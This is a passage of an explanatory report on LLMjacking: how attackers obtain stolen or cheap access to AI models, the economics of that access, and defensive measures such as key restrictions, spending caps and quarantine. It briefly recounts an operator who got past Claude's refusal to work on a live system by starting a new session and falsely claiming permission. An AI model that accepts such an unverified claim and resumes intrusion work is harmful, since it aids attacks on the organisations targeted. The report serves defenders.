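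The operator used Claude to maintain the scanner and pick out the most valuable victims. According to Check Point Research, the operator reached Claude through the standard API. A stolen key would work through the same API, so API access doesn't prove that the operator was paying. But Check Point Research thought the harvested keys were probably for future attacks, and it didn't report that the operator had used them in this one.

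Other attackers have used commercial AI without any reported theft of access. In late June, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code against six organisations, including an Australian energy utility. In one intrusion, Claude refused to continue because it was working on a live system without confirmed permission. The operator started a new session and claimed to have permission, and Claude then helped, according to Help Net Security. An attacker who can get past a refusal that easily has less reason to look for a stolen account.

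People who don't want to use their own accounts can open false ones and use up the free trials. This was the main method in Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report. Okta found that a resale service built on $100 bonus credits from Amazon had nearly 900 active users.

Free plans are another source of model access. Many require only an email address, and Fishbein found one that allowed a billion tokens a month to anyone with a verified phone number. That is almost four times the estimate for the Mexican break-ins, although the free models may not have been good enough to carry out those break-ins.

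Attackers can also run open-weight models on their own machines, which requires suitable hardware, or in hijacked clouds, which requires a break-in. Neither depends on an account that an AI company can close. RAGE, a framework that attacks internet servers to mine cryptocurrency on them, used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to advise its operator. Help Net Security didn't say whether the model ran locally or through DeepSeek's own service.

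The security company Rapid7 studied criminal AI services and found that free tools and stolen access to legitimate AI were often the default at the cheap end of the market. Some expensive services claimed to host their own models. This suggests that stolen access matters most to less skilled criminals, who may also be less likely to build something like exploit_agent. However, Google's discovery about Xanthorox showed that claims of self-hosting are unreliable.

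Fishbein ranked several ways of getting AI access and judged open servers the most durable. Leaked keys scored lowest for how much use an attacker could expect, because so few still worked. That score is probably too low for keys taken directly from companies, because some of those keys worked long enough for bills to reach nearly $1 million.

Attackers have several good alternatives to stolen access, and many use them. Stolen access is also a source, but no published evidence shows what share of autonomous attacks rely on it.

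### Low cost and anonymity

A stolen key saves its user money and hides them from the AI company, so it's often hard to tell which benefit the user wanted.

Google suspects that the espionage group UNC6508 ran AI models in hijacked clouds. The group could probably afford ordinary AI subscriptions, which are less trouble, so if it did this, the reason was more likely privacy than saving money.

VAPT's operator, by contrast, was probably drawn mainly by the free model rather than by the chance to hide. The connections came from ordinary home or small-business internet lines in India, and Clark thought the changes of IP address were normal for such lines. Someone determined to stay hidden would probably have taken more care.

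Anonymity could become more valuable even if AI becomes cheaper. A normal account leaves a payment record, and Anthropic now asks some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. An attacker who can't pass that check may pay more than the official price for an established company's account. Check Point Research noted that misuse of a stolen key also points investigators towards its legitimate owner.

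Price and anonymity can also vary separately. A discounted account in the buyer's own name doesn't hide the buyer's identity. An attacker who runs a model on their own graphics chips gets privacy, but the hardware may cost thousands of dollars.

Because stolen access is anonymous, the evidence is also harder to interpret. All the attacks in Check Point Research's digest were discovered through the attackers' own mistakes or monitoring by AI companies. Reports based on that monitoring, such as Anthropic's November 2025 account of the Chinese espionage campaign, may miss many attacks that used stolen access.

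Attackers' servers are a less biased source, because attackers can leave a server exposed whether or not they use a stolen AI account. Investigators have recovered material from the servers behind the Mexican break-ins, Bissa, Recon and exploit_agent. Published reports on these four cases don't show that any of the attacks ran on stolen AI access. Four cases are too few to show that this is rare, but they are some evidence against the idea that most automated attackers depend on stolen access.

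### Can one attack pay for the next?

Automated attacks could, in principle, supply their own AI access. Agents break into companies and collect credentials, some of which are AI keys. The attacker uses those keys to run more agents, which collect more keys. Investigators have seen parts of this loop in several cases:

| Case | What AI did | AI keys in the haul | Who paid for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
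| Six-hour theft | ran the scanning and theft | not reported | unknown |
| Recon | helped look for targets | yes | unknown |
| Zerofot | helped write the software | yes | unknown |
| Bissa Scanner | helped the operator manage it | yes | unknown |
| QUIETVAULT | searched victims' machines for secrets | not reported | probably the victims |
| VAPT | guided the hacking tool | none reported, practice targets only | the server's owner |

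QUIETVAULT, malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in November 2025, steals credentials that programmers use to publish code, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more secrets. A victim who pays for those tools also pays for the search. The case covers two parts of the loop, since the attacker uses someone else's AI access to help steal credentials. Google doesn't describe the attacker using the stolen secrets to run AI elsewhere.

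Investigators did not show in any of the six cases that keys stolen in one automated attack were used to run another. Each step is technically easy, so it may well have happened unnoticed.

Whether such a loop would grow depends on how long the keys last. Suppose a stolen key works long enough to run ten attacks, and one attack in five produces a new working AI key. Each key then leads to two more on average, and the supply grows. If owners cancel their keys after four attacks, each key leads to only 0.8 new ones, and the attacker eventually runs out unless there is another source of keys.

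Attackers can pay for further attacks without stealing AI keys. RAGE's operator found Amazon credentials on one exposed server, used them to enter the victim's cloud, and searched there for more credentials. The RAGE framework mines cryptocurrency, and its operator could spend the proceeds on AI. A group like TeamPCP, which works with extortion gangs, might be able to buy more AI access with its share of one ransom than it would get from a large batch of stolen keys, which could stop working at any time.

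### What a discount would change

Few people have published what an AI hacking run costs, and the best available figure comes from defensive research. Claude Mythos used roughly $20,000 of compute to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to Check Point Research. That figure excludes the cost of breaking into a network.

Resellers' advertised discounts would change the cost as follows:

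| Discount | Cost of the search | Searches a $20,000 budget would buy |
|---|---|---|
| none | $20,000 | 1 |
| 40% | $12,000 | 1.7 |
| 76% | $4,800 | 4.2 |
| 97% | $600 | 33 |

These prices are optimistic for the attacker. The 76 and 97 percent discounts were for subscriptions, which have usage limits, so a buyer might need dozens of accounts to get $20,000 worth of use. Keys could also fail halfway through a search.

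Access was a bigger barrier to this search than cost. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so a criminal with $20,000 couldn't simply have bought the same run. But if criminals can get a model of that quality, a 97 percent discount would let someone who could afford one search at full price run 33.

The Mexican break-ins probably worked differently. A 97 percent discount on the estimated $2,700 cost would have saved the attacker about $2,600 over roughly seven weeks. The attacker also had to write more than a thousand prompts and decide what to do with the results, so their own time was more likely the limit than money. Someone willing to do that work, with tax records and patient files within reach, is unlikely to have abandoned the attack to avoid spending another $2,600.

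Discounts matter most when an attacker makes many attempts and few succeed. If an agent spends $5 on each website and gets into one in a thousand, the AI costs $5,000 per break-in at full price. An attacker who earns $1,000 from each break-in would lose money at that price, and also at discounts of 40 and 76 percent, which reduce the cost to $3,000 and $1,200. At 97 percent off, the cost falls to $150 and the attack becomes profitable.

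These figures are invented, and nobody outside Google and the attackers knows how often a system like exploit_agent succeeds. But they show that cheaper access would most plausibly lead to more attacks on small companies and neglected websites, which may not be worth attacking at full price.

### Hultquist's cost advantage

Hultquist made a broader version of this argument in his September interview with the Financial Times. According to 龙, he said stolen compute gives attackers an economic or efficiency advantage, because they get it for much less while defenders pay full price. In some cases, a victim pays for both the attackers' compute and its own.

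The argument works best for mass attacks, where an agent can fail on 999 websites and only needs to succeed on one, while a defender has to protect every site. If failed attempts cost almost nothing, the attacker has little reason to stop.

One objection is that defenders paying full price may still get more for their money than attackers who get a large discount. The developer of a web application can pay once to find a flaw, and the fix protects every customer who installs it, while many attackers may each have to pay to find and exploit the same flaw. Defenders also have the source code, permission to test their own systems and sometimes earlier access to the best models.

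Defenders are also often shorter of time than of tokens. Check Point Research reported that attackers exploited a flaw in LMDeploy, a program for running AI models, within 12 hours of the flaw's publication. A company that needs a week to test and install an update wouldn't be much safer if its AI were free. Attackers are no less dangerous in such cases, but their advantage comes from speed.

The price of stolen accounts is a more serious problem for the idea that cheap access is driving the growth in attacks. Automated attacks advanced quickly in 2026 even though the average price of a stolen AI account more than doubled. Better models and better attack software are more likely causes, and they could also explain why criminals became willing to pay more for accounts.

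Stolen access may still have helped. An account that goes from $6 to $12 is still much cheaper than a $200 subscription, and some attackers might have done less if they had to pay full price. A good test would be to check whether automated attacks fall after AI companies cancel a large batch of stolen keys, but no known study has done this.

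## Which measures cut off stolen access, and who pays

Only AI providers can cancel stolen keys in large batches. Their customers have to make keys harder to steal or less useful once stolen. Sugue listed several ways to do this that Google's November 2 report recommended. They interrupt a theft at different stages.

| Measure | Stage it interrupts | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning code for exposed secrets | before the theft | keys copied before the scan, or taken from somewhere else |
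| Phishing-resistant login | break-in through an employee's account | stolen API keys and session credentials |
| Restricting keys by model and use | testing and using the key | use that stays within the restrictions |
| Alarm on newly activated AI services | preparing the account | theft from a company that already uses the service |
| Model quotas | heavy use | slow, steady theft |
| Spending cap | heavy use | charges below the cap, or before it takes effect |

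### Keeping keys from thieves

Scanning works best before programmers publish their code. Strangers tried Entro's decoy keys after an average of 17 minutes, so a nightly scan will usually find a published key too late. The company then has to cancel the key, which programmers often fail to do. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* examined more than 22,000 working secrets on the code-hosting sites Bitbucket and GitLab. Most programmers who tried to fix a leak overwrote the file, deleted the project or rewrote its history. None of these steps cancels the key, so anyone who has copied it can still use it. However, the study started from secrets that still worked, so it would have missed many programmers who cancelled theirs.

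Phishing-resistant login uses something like a physical security key that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. It could have prevented some takeovers of employees' cloud accounts. It probably wouldn't have stopped UNC6993's fake portal, which sent victims to the real site. It also wouldn't stop malware that copies session credentials from a browser, a method Okta described.

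### Making a stolen key less useful

A restricted key works only with the services its owner has chosen. Restricting keys would have prevented the thefts in which old Google Maps keys gave strangers access to Gemini. Limiting a key to one small model also lowers the key's resale value, because mixers' customers want the leading models.

Unit 42 also recommended that companies replace permanent keys with short-lived credentials and allow access only from their own network. The network limit would especially hinder a mixer, because a mixer sends requests from its own server. The limit wouldn't stop an intruder working inside the victim's cloud, like the one who hosted a public gateway there.

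An alarm on newly activated AI services best suits companies that don't use AI. If nobody there has a reason to turn on Amazon's Bedrock, its activation is a clear sign of trouble, and Google advises treating it as a critical security incident. At a company where fifty teams are trying new models, the same alarm would go off constantly, and staff might start to ignore it.

### Budget alerts and spending caps

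A budget alert is a message the provider sends when spending passes a chosen amount, but charges continue until someone acts. With a hard spending cap, the provider stops accepting new requests when spending reaches the limit.

Suppose a thief costs a company $125,000 an hour, the rate in the Jet Night case if all the charges came from the eight-hour burst of calls. The bill then depends on when the alert arrives and how long staff take to find and cancel the key:

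| Alert arrives after | Bill at that point | Bill if staff need two more hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $125,000 | $375,000 |
| 4 hours | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| 8 hours | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |

A $5,000 cap would limit the loss much better, but the bill would still reach about $26,000. Billing data can arrive about ten minutes late, according to Google's *Billing*, a guide to paying for the Gemini API, and in ten minutes this thief would spend about another $21,000.

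Alerts can be slow. In a 2026 forum post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, someone whose family runs a tyre shop in Brazil described a $14,000 bill. An automated warning about suspicious activity came two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* reported that 90.5 percent of accounts with leaked Amazon cloud keys had no alerts set up.

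Google Cloud made spending caps generally available in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that each cap covers one service in one project. A company with 30 projects would need 60 caps to cover both the Gemini API and Google's Agent Platform in all of them. Software can create the caps in bulk, but a company that has never used AI is unlikely to think of setting them, even though thieves may turn on AI services using its account.

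An intruder with enough control over billing can also lift a cap, which then normally stays off for the rest of the month, so companies should let very few accounts change caps.

### How long leaked keys keep working

Google bases most of its recommendations on its own cases. No known study compares losses at companies that restrict keys, set caps or use phishing-resistant login with losses at companies that don't. However, researchers have measured how long leaked keys remain valid.

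Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) retested 10,616 keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that had appeared in public over the previous four years. On August 10, 2026, 88 percent still worked. The typical working key was five years old, and its owner had never replaced it.

By contrast, almost none of the AI providers' keys that Fishbein checked still worked. The samples differ, but the providers' policies may differ too. AI providers may cancel the leaked keys they find, whereas AWS quarantines them by blocking certain actions. AWS notifies the owner but leaves the key active to avoid disrupting the customer's systems, so the owner has to cancel it.

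AWS has extended the quarantine to cover AI. In October 2024, Sysdig reported that the quarantine now blocked five kinds of request to Bedrock. AWS later introduced keys specifically for Bedrock, and some leaked on GitHub within two weeks, according to *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* by Wiz, a cloud security company. Wiz recommended that AWS search GitHub for these keys too, and AWS now quarantines the ones it finds there.

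A quarantined key can therefore pass Truffle Security's test but be useless for LLMjacking. Most of the working keys don't seem to be in quarantine, though. ITPro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026) reported that 929 of 7,590 active users with leaked keys (about 12 percent) had the quarantine policy attached. Of those, 112 had a version that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left the keys working for years after a warning. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* added that the quarantine still permits damaging actions. None of this research measured whether quarantine reduces victims' bills.

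Even security specialists can be slow to cancel keys. A public GitHub project created in November 2025 exposed credentials belonging to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported* (2026) found that one powerful key worked until May 21, 2026, three days after the press reported the leak. Other credentials from the project still worked on that date.

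A thief used a key belonging to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, for three weeks (METR, 2026), in what appears to be the $600,000 theft that Duggan described. The theft didn't stand out to METR's staff because they were used to enormous token volumes and strange error messages. The key had no spending limit, and METR had no way to set one. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and shortened the life of its credentials.

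### What only providers can do

Providers can cap spending for customers who never think to set a cap themselves. Google limits new paying users of the Gemini API to $250 a month. The limit later rises to $2,000, and eventually to between $20,000 and $100,000 or more. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* explains that the increases are automatic as a customer's use and payment history grow.

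The limit can rise well beyond what a customer needs. A customer qualifies for the highest tier after paying $1,000 in total and waiting 30 days. Spending on any Google Cloud product counts, so a company that has only stored files there could qualify. The three-person team in Mexico could too, because its normal $180 a month adds up to more than $1,000 in six months. If the current limits had applied in February, when thieves took the team's key, its bill might have been about $20,000 instead of $82,000, or it might have been no lower.

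New customers now usually pay in advance, which limits the loss to roughly their balance unless they have turned on automatic top-ups. But the Gemini API's built-in caps don't apply to customers who pay by invoice. These are often large companies, whose keys are worth the most to thieves.

Low default caps can also hurt honest customers. In *Gemini API Tier Upgrade Not Working*, a developer complained that the $250 limit had cut off an application with real users. The developer's company had already spent nearly $2,000 and wanted to spend more, but the automatic upgrade hadn't happened. A thief who uses up a victim's allowance can cause the same problem, because Google pauses the victim's own requests too.

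Torii, a software management company, noted that OpenAI, like Google, caps a month's spending, while AWS caps a single run of an AI agent. Each limit covers only that provider's services, so a thief with keys to three providers can run up a separate bill at each.

Providers can also compare traffic across customers, which no victim can do. A server that sends requests with the keys of 40 unrelated companies may belong to a mixer, but it may also belong to a legitimate software company whose customers supply their own keys. Blocking every such server would therefore cut off honest users. According to PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, resale services spread their traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms. Each provider may therefore have only part of the evidence.

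A seller who promises free replacements has already planned for losing accounts, so closing one does little harm. Faster bans would hurt more: if logins sold for $6 a month lasted a day instead of a week, the seller could afford only 20 cents for each replacement instead of $1.50. Closing a mixer's whole pool at once would be better still, since the gateway would have no other key to switch to.

With stolen access, though, the account usually belongs to the victim. A customer's post, *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*, quotes Google's notice suspending the customer's project for "abusive activity consistent with hijacking". The suspension would have stopped both the thief and the customer's own work.

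Providers can also suspend the wrong customer. Hale (2026) reported in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* that Railway, which runs other companies' software, blamed a mistaken suspension for a major outage. A provider that bans accounts faster will probably make more of these mistakes.

Identity checks like Anthropic's make it harder to open trial accounts in bulk, but they don't stop a thief who has a company's key, because the thief doesn't need to sign up. Honest customers give up some privacy, and those without a suitable document may lose access.

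Changing a default setting can protect people who have never heard of the problem. According to the Brazilian forum post, Google was due to fully enforce restrictions on keys like the family's on June 19, nine days after the attack.

### Who pays for the stolen tokens

Fraudulent charges appear on the bill like any others, so the victim has to ask for the money back. Under Google Cloud's instructions, customers are responsible for spending above a cap when slow reporting delays its enforcement. According to Techzine, AWS says customers must manage and replace their own keys. That doesn't directly settle who pays, but it means a victim who left a key in public code has a weak case for a refund.

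These policies don't show who would pay under OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Microsoft's contracts. Unit 42 wrote that victims have "very little recourse" to recover the money.

Several customers disputed charges with Google in 2026. Google had not reduced the Mexican team's $82,314 bill by early March, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).

The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* described a customer named Danan, who said he had set spending caps. His charges still reached $10,138 within minutes, almost entirely for AI video and images, which he had never used. Google told him it had found no evidence of fraud and refused a refund. Danan said he had followed Google's advice in making the key public. The Brazilian family asked Google for a full refund and disputed the charges with its bank.

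The Ukrainian site dev.ua collected headlines from similar complaints, including one about $1,800 in charges despite a $100 limit. Another customer wrote that Google had spotted $975 of fraud and sent one email at 11 pm before the bill grew to $18,596. These details come from the customers themselves, none of whom reported a refund. People who get their money back quickly have less reason to complain in public, so refunds may be more common than these cases suggest.

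Weiss (2023), in *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*, reported on Google's offer to cover the costs of cryptomining attacks. There is no known equivalent for LLMjacking.

METR didn't have to pay for the stolen tokens because the model's developer had given it free credits. The developer bore the loss, which was probably less than $600,000 because running a model normally costs less than the retail price.

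When victims pay for stolen usage, providers have less reason to prevent theft, since they charge the same for a stolen token as for any other. They can still lose the cost of running the models if a small company can't pay its bill, and customers who feel cheated may leave. Customers have more reason to prevent theft, but they can't speed up billing data or compare their traffic with other companies'.

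Credit cards work differently because US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to catch fraud early. Under a similar rule for AI, customers might take less care of their keys, and a dishonest customer could use $10,000 worth of tokens and blame a thief. METR's case also suggests that moving the cost to the provider isn't enough to stop theft quickly, because the theft still lasted three weeks.

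The case for making providers pay is strongest for charges above a spending cap, because the customer has already set the cap and only the provider can make it take effect sooner.

### What attackers can still use

Google Cloud's spending caps don't shut down machines that are already running, which continue to add charges. The caps would therefore do little against an intruder who rents graphics chips in the victim's name to run an open-weight model. Quotas on the chips could limit the loss, or staff could notice the new machines.

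None of these measures affects an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, because no provider is involved. Attackers don't need much expertise to get such a model. Fishbein found that some AI tools sold on criminal forums are open-weight models that sellers have adapted for hacking.

According to Sugue, Hultquist said that locking down AI access would protect others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". This would work only where attackers can't easily replace the access they lose. exploit_agent used local models as well as commercial ones, so cancelling its API keys might have slowed or weakened it without stopping it.
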